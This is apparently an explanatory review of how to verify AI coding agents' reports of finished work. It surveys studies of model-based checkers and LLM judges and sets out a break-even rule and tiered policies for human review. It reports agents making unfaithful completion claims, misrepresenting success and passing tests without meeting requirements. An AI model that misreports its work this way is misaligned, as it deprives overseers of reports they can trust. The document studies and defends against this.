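Developers can check the tests themselves by deliberately breaking the code. The simplest way is to follow Willison's rule that a new test should fail without the change. For a speed improvement, someone has to time the old and new code instead. Developers can also disable a function that the agent says it delivered, as Ma and colleagues did. If all the tests still pass, either the tests don't check that function or the product doesn't use it, and a developer would want to know which before accepting the work. Neither method will catch a wrong expected value like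 the £4 delivery charge, so someone has to compare that value with the requirement.

Using the product can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for. A developer who tried to install the Copilot agent's table in a new application would have found within minutes that there was no library to install. One realistic query that joined two tables and grouped the result could have exposed the faulty database. The person should use the product for its intended purpose, with inputs the agent didn't choose, because opening the demo and clicking on a column would have shown nothing wrong. A few minutes of use covers only a few cases, so it can't replace a broad set of tests.

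Even all four together can't prove that the work is complete. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that a small gap on their own benchmark shows only that a program handled the combinations they tested.

### What researchers have yet to measure

SpecBench and *Building to the Test* show that agents can pass tests without meeting the requirement, but not how often this happens in ordinary projects, where tasks are usually smaller than writing a compiler. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of agents' pull requests that teams have accepted, write new tests from the original requests, and count how many pull requests fail them. They should do the same with human pull requests, since people also write code that passes its tests but doesn't do what was asked.

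There is less evidence on reviewers. None of these studies gave experienced developers a set of coding tasks reported as complete, with a known share of false reports, and recorded which ones they accepted. Such an experiment could measure misuse and disuse directly. It could also compare developers who read only the report with others who spent ten minutes reading the diff or using the product.

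## Whether another model can check the report

People skim an agent's log or skip it, but a second language model could read every entry and send people only the doubtful claims. If that worked reliably, evidence would take little effort to get, and the three views would disagree about much less. A team could check every report without delaying the work, and an agent's track record would consist of checked reports. Model developers would also have a way to score honesty in training.

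The published results conflict. One checker found 87% of the unfaithful claims in its test with few false alarms, but others did little better than guessing.

### A checker that works claim by claim

Yang and colleagues built their checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models. The checker receives the complete report and only the log up to that point, so a user's later complaint can't reveal the answer. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, citing the relevant evidence and giving a reason. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found in other sessions, such as attributing a check to the wrong version.

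They tested it on 2,356 claims from their random sample of reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and logs with only a plain question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods with three measures:

recall = unfaithful claims flagged ÷ all unfaithful claims

precision = unfaithful claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

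F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. A checker that approved every claim would score well on faithful claims but zero on unfaithful ones.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
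| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

These rates imply that FaithDetector caught about 420 of some 483 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones. The plain question caught about 288 and wrongly flagged 78. For example, FaithDetector caught the false claim about "infinite scroll", which the plain question missed. But it wrongly flagged a claim about the file created by an installation command, because there was no separate check that the file existed.

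The plain question may have been at a disadvantage, because a model asked to find "any" problems might name two and stop. The test also favoured FaithDetector in some ways. The same team defined the kinds of false claim, built the detector and labelled the test claims, and it warns that the labels may share errors with the detector. The researchers left out claims that the records couldn't settle, and they didn't count a false statement as a miss if nobody had listed it as a claim. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a model can audit work reports.

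### Judges that did little better than chance

Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents in tau2-bench had completed their tasks, and turned each answer into a suspicion score. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even with a checklist or, for three of the judges, the full task specification, which the agents hadn't seen. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as a sign that the task was complete.

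A much simpler program that counted words and pairs of words scored 0.83. Unlike the judges, it had been given labelled runs, from which it learned which words and pairs tend to accompany false success. When Advani trained the program on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. It had apparently learned the wording that accompanies false success in one setting, so a software team would need to label its own examples.

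Advani also reports that if someone reviewed the 10% of runs each method rated most suspicious, the word-counting program would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes made up a much larger share of the runs in its test, about 45% compared with about 7% in the program's, as the published precision and recall imply. At 45%, even a perfect judge could have found only 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The real judge was still weak, since about 58% of the runs it flagged were false successes, not much better than the 45% expected from picking runs at random.

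On AppWorld, the program scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but these scores are weaker evidence about checking reports than they seem. Every run in that test had failed, and the score measured how well each method separated agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The judges were asked a different question: whether the task was complete. A judge that answered "no" with full confidence every time would have been right every time and still scored 0.5. The judges also saw only the names of the agent's calls, not the results. The program's 0.95 is of limited use too, since AppWorld already records which agents claimed success.

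### A judge that gave the agent too much credit

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's simple rules couldn't match some claims to an action, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the session's log supported those claims. To test the model, they labeled 99 of the claims by hand without looking at its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
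| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, while the human coder found support for 36%. Of the 63 claims the human coder found unsupported, the model identified only 26.

They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%, but some agreement would happen by chance. Two people who labelled claims at random in the same proportions would agree about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

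kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge that read the full log agreed with a rule-based check on 77.6% of answers, but kappa was only 0.09 because both rejected most of the answers.

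A judge can also be too strict. *PROBE* (2026) describes one that looked for policy violations in the work of tool-using agents. It flagged 77% of 207 cases, whereas people flagged 20%. It missed four real violations and raised 121 false alarms. A team therefore can't assume that a judge is too lenient and adjust for that.

### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

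| | Yang and colleagues | Advani, tau2-bench | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| What it read | The report and the log before it | The conversation and tool results, or part of them | The claim and a list of candidate actions |
| Guidance | Known kinds of false claim | General prompts, some with a checklist or the task specification | A request for a verdict |
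| Unit judged | One claim | A whole run | One claim that simple rules couldn't match |
| Who made the labels | One researcher, with a second checking | A program that inspected the final state, plus the wording of the closing message | A human coder reading the log |

A model's strength clearly affects how well it can check an agent's work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models the same test, which was to read logs of coding agents and decide whether the agent had met a specific requirement. The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of two shares: the met requirements that the model correctly judged as met, and the unmet ones it correctly judged as unmet. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, close to the human annotators' 90.5%, while the weakest model scored 61.7%.

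The same measure, calculated from the other studies' published figures, is about 92% for FaithDetector, 78% for the plain question and 61% for the Haiku judge. The studies used different claims and labels, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between Haiku and FaithDetector is about as wide as the gap between weak and strong models on a single test.

Guidance matters too, since FaithDetector did better than the plain question with the same model. Yang and colleagues can't say which part of their method helped, because it differed from the plain question in several ways. Advani's checklist did little for older judges, so instructions may help only a model that can follow them through a long log. Peng and colleagues found that weaker models were also more sensitive to the wording of the instructions.

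Access to the log has a less predictable effect. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, asked two models to spot false claims of completion from the final report alone, the report plus the last 30% of the log, or the whole log. On average, the full log raised DeepSeek-V3.2's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The researchers suspect that old errors and abandoned drafts in the log distract the judging model.

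GPT-4o-mini is weaker than the GPT-4o that Advani tested, yet it never scored below 0.72 in this experiment, so weak models alone can't explain Advani's low scores. The kind of failure may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues made tasks fail by withholding a file or source that the agent needed, which often leaves an obvious trace. But a customer-service agent can fail by changing the wrong detail of a booking, and every call in its log may look normal.

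Xu and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the agent's internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it works, and the classifier scored 0.91 to 0.93. But this requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents usually don't have.

Narrow questions seem easier for a model to answer than broad ones. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model only had to say what kind of action each step was, and its kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. With this in mind, Smyth and colleagues used a program to work out which files an agent had opened, and used a model only to interpret what the report claimed about them. This division seems sensible because it avoids making a model search a long log for facts or a program interpret English.

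A more basic difference is where the labels came from. Yang and colleagues labelled claims by reading the log, so their test measures how well FaithDetector reads a log compared with a careful person. Advani's main label came from the final state of the system, which is what a customer cares about but may be hard to infer from a transcript. Human labels can also be unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich at first allowed the answer "partial", which made up 77% of the human judgements, and later settled on a yes-or-no choice. Some of the disagreement with Haiku is probably about where to draw the line between yes and no.

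The most likely explanation is that a strong model can read a log nearly as well as a person if it has a specific claim to check and knows what to look for. An older model that has to give one verdict on a whole run does much worse. None of the three studies can confirm this, because none varied these conditions separately.

### When unfaithful claims are rare

FaithDetector's precision depends on how common unfaithful claims are. About one in five claims in its test was unfaithful. For a more reliable agent, the share might be only 2%. Yang and colleagues did not publish figures for that case, so the calculation below applies their error rates to a different mix of claims.

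FaithDetector correctly passed 97.76% of the faithful claims, so its false-alarm rate was 2.24%. Suppose it checks 10,000 claims, of which 2% are unfaithful:

1. There are 200 unfaithful claims and 9,800 faithful ones.
2. It flags 86.98% of the 200, which is 174, and misses 26.
3. It wrongly flags 2.24% of the 9,800, which is about 220.
4. Its precision is 174 ÷ (174 + 220), or about 44%.

| Share of claims that are unfaithful | Correct flags per 10,000 claims | False alarms | Precision |
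|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (as in the test) | 1,783 | 178 | 91% |
| 10% | 870 | 202 | 81% |
| 5% | 435 | 213 | 67% |
| 2% | 174 | 220 | 44% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but in the last one most of the claims it flags are faithful. It would still be useful there, because a developer who looked into all 394 flagged claims would find 174 of the 200 unfaithful ones, and fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged claims would be unfaithful. But only 44% of the flagged claims are unfaithful, which is far too low for a system that blocks a merge automatically.

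False alarms also add up within a report. With nearly six claims per report, about one in eight entirely faithful reports would get at least one false alarm if false alarms occur at random.

The result is worse if the team cares only about serious errors. Suppose a fifth of claims are unfaithful, as in the test, but only 2% of all claims are unfaithful in a way that would change a decision. FaithDetector would flag about 1,960 of every 10,000 claims, and about 174 of those flags, or 9%, would identify serious errors. Most of the other flags would be correct but minor. The checker would need to rank its findings by importance, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

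All of this assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may change as agents improve, because the false claims that remain in their reports could be harder to catch.

### Mistakes that models share

A team might use two checkers to catch more unfaithful claims. If each misses 13% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13). But if they miss the same claims, 13% will still get through.

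Models' mistakes tend to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base model, and between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A checker from another company should help, but its errors probably won't be independent of the agent's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges from different vendors made related errors, and this remained true of each vendor's more advanced models.

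A checker that misread Biome's summary line in the same way as the agent, for example, would find the line in the log and approve the claim that the code was clean.

Asking an agent to check its own report is even less reliable than asking another model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves, and that the effect is strongest for actions they have just generated.

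Shared errors may also explain some of the Haiku judge's leniency. Haiku is a Claude model, and most of the sessions it judged came from Claude Code, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list as a limitation. FaithDetector used GPT-6 Astra, a model from a different company, on sessions from the same collection. But GPT-6 Astra is also much stronger than Haiku, so we can't tell whether Haiku was more lenient because of shared errors or because it is a weaker model.

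### What the log never recorded

Even a model that reads the log perfectly can't find evidence that isn't in it. In the case of the plugin that hung, a checker could have pointed out that nobody had tried the real application, but it couldn't have known what would happen there.

A checker therefore needs a third answer, "not established", for claims that the log neither supports nor contradicts. FaithDetector gives only two answers. Its published accuracy also excludes claims that the annotators couldn't settle, but reports in daily use would still contain such claims, many of them about outcomes.

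*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether an agent had completed tasks on a computer. A model that read the agent's steps and looked at screenshots matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that inspected the application's state matched it on 113. The model often saw only a small part of a terminal's output and had to guess the rest. But someone has to write such a program for each kind of task, whereas a model can read any log.

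A checker could also have its own tools, to list the tables in a database or look up which commit a pull request points to on the hosting site. It would then collect new evidence, as the first view requires, instead of auditing old evidence. But its statement that it had verified the work would be another completion claim, so it should provide the command it ran and the result for a person or a simple program to confirm.

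### Testing the explanations separately

A fair test of the checkers could use recent reports from several agents, along with software that annotators can run. The same kind of sample would also show how often reports are false. Two people who built none of the checkers should label each claim independently, with "unclear" as an option.

This would take a lot of work. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours to label 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes each. At that speed, 10,000 claims would take around 2,000 hours, and running the software would add more time. The researchers could save time by labelling every claim that at least one checker flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar method. Two models from different vendors labelled 150 runs, then people reviewed all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which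 they agreed. Reviewing some of the runs on which the models agreed is essential because both models can be wrong.

The researchers would then change one condition at a time. They could give the same claims to an older model and a newer one, using either FaithDetector's instructions or a plain question. Each model would first see only the report, then the log as well, and finally the running software. Some checkers should come from the same family as the agent and others from a different one. If GPT-4o did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra with FaithDetector's instructions, the instructions would matter more than the model. If Astra also stayed near 0.65 on tau2-bench, the transcripts would probably be the obstacle.

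The results should include separate recall figures for action claims, outcome claims, and mistakes that would change a decision. They should also include the number of false alarms on ordinary work, where unfaithful claims may be much rarer than one in five. Many teams could rely on a checker for routine work if it caught nearly all the serious false claims about outcomes, whichever company's agent wrote them. If it did well only on claims about actions, they would still have to run the software.

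## When a check is worth its cost

Even an accurate checker takes time to run, and someone has to look into what it flags. People who want evidence for every claim and people who would give weight to an agent's good record disagree partly about whether checking is worth that time. A team can roughly estimate whether it is.

### The break-even rule

Four quantities matter for any one claim:

- p, the chance that the claim is false in a way that matters
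- d, the chance that the check finds the problem if there is one
- L, the loss the team avoids by finding it now instead of later
- c, the cost of the check

The check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes five minutes, catches 80% of false claims, and saves an hour each time it catches one. The check saves time on average if p, the probability that a claim is false, is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 10%. A developer who thinks the agent is wrong about this kind of claim one time in five should therefore run the check, but can skip it if they think the rate is one in fifty.

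The answer changes a lot with the cost and the loss. These are the break-even values of p if the check still finds 80% of false claims:

| Cost of the check | Finding the error saves 10 minutes | Saves 1 hour | Saves 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 minutes | 62.5% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 30 minutes | Never worth it | 62.5% | 7.8% |

It is easy to overestimate L by counting work that someone would have to do anyway, such as pushing the merge in r6748 to the contributor's fork.

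The value of d depends on what might be wrong. For the misdirected push, rerunning the 225 tests would have had a d close to zero, while comparing two commit identifiers would have had a d close to one and taken about a minute.

Repeating a check is usually worth less than making it the first time. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false and the check finds 16 of them. Of the 84 claims that pass, four are false, so p falls from 20% to just under 5%. If catching a false claim saves an hour, a second five-minute check would now take more time than it saves on average. Its d would probably be lower too, because the first check already missed the remaining false claims.

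The same test applies to the extra time a more thorough check takes. If a 30-minute review finds 95% of false claims, the additional 25 minutes raise d by only 0.15. With p at 10%, they are worth spending only if finding the error saves nearly 28 hours.

False alarms make a check slightly harder to justify. If the five-minute check wrongly flags 5% of true claims and each false alarm wastes 20 minutes, the break-even p rises from about 10% to 12%.

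*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this trade-off more fully for a worker who can hand a task to AI. It accounts for the work of checking the result and of redoing the task after finding an error. It also gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs, which seems right for software teams. A reviewer spends their own time on the check, while the company or its customers often bear the loss from a missed error. If a manager judges reviewers by how many pull requests they clear, skipping a check can make sense for the reviewer even when it is bad for the company.

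### Why 37% is the wrong value for p

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. That is well above 10%, but it doesn't show that every report needs a five-minute check. The figure includes errors that wouldn't lose anyone an hour. It is also a rate per report, whereas a developer often needs to check only one claim, and it comes from public projects that may be very different from the developer's own.

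Suppose a developer can check a whole report in five minutes, with the same 80% chance of finding a false claim. If 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, the check is worth making when at least 28% of those reports contain one that would waste an hour of the developer's time. That could easily be true, but the studies of work reports don't give this percentage.

Agents severely misrepresented their success in 2% of sessions, and with p that low, the check is worthwhile only if finding the problem saves more than five hours. Catching a severe false claim about a production system could save that much time, though catching one about a weekend prototype probably wouldn't.

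A developer also has information about the specific report that an average leaves out. If the agent says that a bug is gone but the log shows no attempt to reproduce it, p is higher than for a claim supported by an appropriate check.

### What a record of past checks is worth

A team's own record is a better source for p. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a simple way to estimate a rate from such a record, for use in online marketplaces. The method adds one to the count of good outcomes and one to the count of bad outcomes, then uses the results as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. With no outcomes yet, the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

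For work reports, the average of the curve gives

expected false rate = (false claims found + 1) ÷ (claims checked + 2)

If a team has checked 20 claims and found two false, the expected rate of false claims is 3 in 22, or 13.6%. That is above the 10% break-even, so the five-minute check is still worth making. Nine more clean checks would bring the rate to 3 in 31, or 9.7%, just below break-even.

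Twenty checks leave a lot of doubt, though. After two false claims in 20, the middle 95% of the curve runs from about 3% to 30%, so the agent could be very reliable or quite bad.

It also takes many clean checks to show that an agent's claims are rarely false. An agent whose claims are false 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 checks in a row, so a team needs about 59 clean checks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. If each check finds only 80% of false claims, the team needs 74. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300, even with perfect checks.

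These calculations assume that developers check a random sample of the agent's claims. The agent will seem less reliable than it is if they check only reports that look suspicious, and more reliable than it is if they check only claims that are easy to confirm.

People don't naturally weigh successes and failures this way. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) fitted a beta model to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones over 100 trials. The model allows a failure to count for more than a success, and for most participants it did. In one example, a success adds 20 to a positive total and a failure adds 50 to a negative total. Under their formula, the trust of a person with those weights would eventually settle at 78% for a system that is right 90% of the time.

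The break-even rule already includes the loss from a failure in L, so giving failures extra weight in the record counts that loss twice. Not all participants showed this pattern. Some participants' ratings swung up and down, and four reported very low trust almost throughout.

### When the record stops applying

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the beta model assumes the chance of success never changes. That chance can change suddenly when the agent's underlying model is replaced, or when the agent meets a different kind of task or an unfamiliar codebase, so 59 clean checks of library updates are weak evidence of how it will handle database migrations. Since breakdowns tend to recur within a project, 59 clean checks in one trouble-free repository are also weaker evidence than 59 spread across many.

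Jøsang and Ismail handle gradual change with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of every older outcome each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the record never counts for more than ten claims, so even after a perfect history the expected rate of false claims is at least 1 in 12, or about 8%. With a factor of 0.98, the limit is 50 claims and the expected rate can fall to about 2%.

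A model upgrade happens all at once, so it may be simpler to reduce the old record's weight on that day. Suppose a team has made 60 clean checks, which gives an expected rate of 1 in 62, or 1.6%. If it counts them as six after an upgrade, the rate becomes 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The five-minute check is then worth making again until the new model has its own record. The one-tenth weight is a guess, and a team that has seen several upgrades could choose a better one.

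Good ratings in the marketplaces could also mislead buyers. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. An agent's record can mislead people in the same way without any such scheme. Fifty accurate reports about small edits improve its average, but the risk may be in the one large migration that follows.

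Jøsang and Ismail let feedback on valuable transactions count for more. A software team might find it easier to keep a separate record for each kind of task, although this leaves less data in each record. If it divides 100 checked claims among five kinds of task and four repositories, it has an average of five per combination. Most teams would have to settle for a few broad groups.

The record of past tasks can also be out of date. Guo and Yang assume that people learn the result of each task immediately, but developers may not discover a false claim until a month later. The claim counts in the agent's favour until someone corrects the record.

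### Long tasks and spot checks

Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose an agent works through ten steps, and its report on each step is true 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten reports will be true only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For all ten to be true 95% of the time, each report would have to be true about 99.5% of the time.

Unfaithful claims probably tend to occur in the same jobs rather than independently, so more jobs are free of them than this calculation suggests, and the bad jobs contain several.

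If a team checks after each of ten steps, at five minutes per check and a d of 0.8, the checks take 50 minutes and leave a 90% chance that no false report gets through. One five-minute check at the end would leave a 92% chance if it had the same d, but a single short check is unlikely to find 80% of everything that could go wrong in ten steps. It may also find an early mistake only after the agent has built nine steps on top of it. It seems best to check the final result every time, and to check earlier only where a lot of later work depends on one step.

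*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) provides some evidence that the timing of checks matters more than their number. The agent solved 76.6% of tasks when a model checked its choices only as the agent was finishing a task, which covered 4% of steps. It solved 75.0% when the model checked every five steps, which covered 21%. The difference is small, and the study measured solved tasks, not whether the agent's reports were truthful.

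Teams may prefer to spot-check a sample of reports. Suppose a team checks 20% of reports at random, and a check has an 80% chance of exposing a false report. The team then has a 16% chance of catching any given false report. If five reports are false, it has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.84⁵) of catching at least one, but on average it accepts more than four of them. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would have to check 56% of all reports.

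Spot checks therefore give weak protection, but they are a good way to estimate p. The break-even rule undervalues them because it counts only the loss on the claim being checked, while the result also helps the team decide how to treat later claims. Even when an agent's rate is well below break-even, it makes sense to keep checking a few reports. Otherwise the record stops growing, and the team may not notice when the agent gets worse.

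### What happens when reviewers run short of time

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mostly by leaving more of the review to software:

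| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-generated code than about human-written code.

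The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Perhaps many of the lost human reviews had not been worth doing, or the automated ones did the job just as well. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, so this result rules out only a sudden drop in quality. The study also covered a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, where reviewing may have been easier than at most companies.

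When reviewers are scarce, c in the break-even rule is more than the minutes a check takes, because those minutes can't be spent on another report. Suppose a reviewer has one free hour and 30 reports, each of which would justify a five-minute check. The reviewer has time for 12 and should pick those with the highest p × d × L, even though checking the others would also have been worthwhile. Jarmak points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more patches.

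When checks take less effort, reviewers can do more of them and seem more willing to do so. Jarmak treats skimming a diff as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and cites studies in which people engaged more with verification when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Linking each claim to its evidence could reduce the effort, and a note such as "this change affects payments" could make the consequences more obvious.

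### A policy in tiers

Nobody is going to calculate p × d × L for every "Done". A team can do the calculation once for a few kinds of work, sorted by how much a false claim would cost and how easily someone could undo the damage. The losses here are illustrative:

| Kind of work | Example | Assumed loss | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo | Renaming functions in a prototype | 10 minutes | Automatic checks on everything, and a person checks one report in ten at random |
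| Costly but easy to undo | Merging a feature into shared code | 1 to 8 hours | A five-minute check of the main claim, until the record for that kind of work puts p below break-even |
| Costly and slow to undo | Releasing a security fix | Several days | The running system every time, whatever the agent's record |
| Impossible to undo | Deleting the only copy of customer data | Possibly no limit | The plan and the target before the agent acts, or don't let it act |

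A good record justifies skipping the check only in the second row. In the first, a five-minute check is worthwhile only if p is above 62.5%, so there would be few checks to skip. In the third, a loss of three working days puts the break-even p at about 0.4%. Starting from a uniform prior, a team would need about 230 clean checks to get the expected rate below that, and by then it would probably be using a different model.

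The last row is different because L is the loss that a check can still prevent. Finding out that the agent deleted the wrong table prevents almost no loss once the data are gone, so the check has to come before the deletion. Some actions belong in this row even though they leave the code unchanged. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent reading a file that exposes secrets, and restoring the old code wouldn't undo the exposure.

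At very high stakes, even checking first may not be enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or decline to act. It proves that an imperfect check is worthwhile only when the stakes are in a middle range. Below that range, the agent would act whatever the check found. Above it, even a clean result leaves too much risk to act, so the check serves no purpose.

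The same reasoning applies when a team decides whether to act on a report. Suppose 10% of claims are false (p = 0.1) and the check catches 80% of those (d = 0.8). About 2.2% of the claims that pass the check are still false. If the team would lose four hours by doing nothing, then acting is a bad bet whenever a mistake would take more than about 184 hours, even after a clean check. In that case, the team needs a better check or a way to lose less time to a mistake.

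Limiting the harm a mistake can do is often a better use of effort. A tested backup can turn a permanent loss into an hour's delay and move the task up two rows. On Jarmak's own site, agents can't write to the production database or publish a page. Everything they produce arrives as a diff, so a false report can do little harm before somebody accepts the change.

A team should agree on its tiers before the reports arrive. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, a tired reviewer at the end of the day will decide case by case, and will probably put too much work in the first row.

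### When nobody knows p or L

Teams rarely know these numbers, so any precise answer may be only a guess. But they need to know only whether p is above break-even, and that is often clear. If a false claim would waste a week of work, a five-minute check is worth running once p exceeds about 0.3%, and few people would trust an agent enough to put p below that. If a false claim would waste only five minutes, the check is never worth running. Cases between these two are harder to judge.

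Even experienced developers can misjudge how long their work takes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether each task could involve AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers could similarly misjudge whether a five-minute check is worth their time.

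The slowdown has probably ended. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new ones, though both margins of error include no change. METR calls the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed also said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

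If the 18% time saving were right, a two-hour task would take about 22 minutes less. That figure already accounts for whatever checking the developers did, so four additional five-minute checks would use up nearly all of the gain. A team that saves five hours on a task has time for many more checks.

A simple log can replace the worst guesses:

| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| p | The result of each random check, with the model version, kind of task and repository, and whether the error would have changed a decision |
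| d | How many planted faults a check finds, and any false claims that it passed and someone discovered later |
| L | The time lost to each false claim that came to light late, minus repairs that the team would have needed anyway |
| c | The minutes that people actively spent on each check, including checks that found nothing |

To estimate d, a team could put 20 known faults into copies of finished work and count how many a check finds. If it finds 16, the beta formula gives an expected d of 17 in 22, or 77%. To estimate c, the team could record when a person starts and stops paying attention. Some of METR's developers found it hard to report their time because they did unrelated work while the agent ran.

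L is the hardest value to estimate from a log because a few disasters can account for most of the loss. Suppose 99 out of 100 false claims waste ten minutes each and the last wastes 100 hours. The average loss is about 70 minutes, which makes a five-minute check worthwhile once p reaches about 9%. A team that hasn't had its disaster yet would put the average at ten minutes and the break-even at 62.5%, so it would skip nearly every check, including the one that could have prevented the 100-hour loss. A team should therefore also record near misses and estimate how much time they could have wasted. It should move a task to a stricter tier if one plausible mistake would lose more time than all the mistakes in the log combined.
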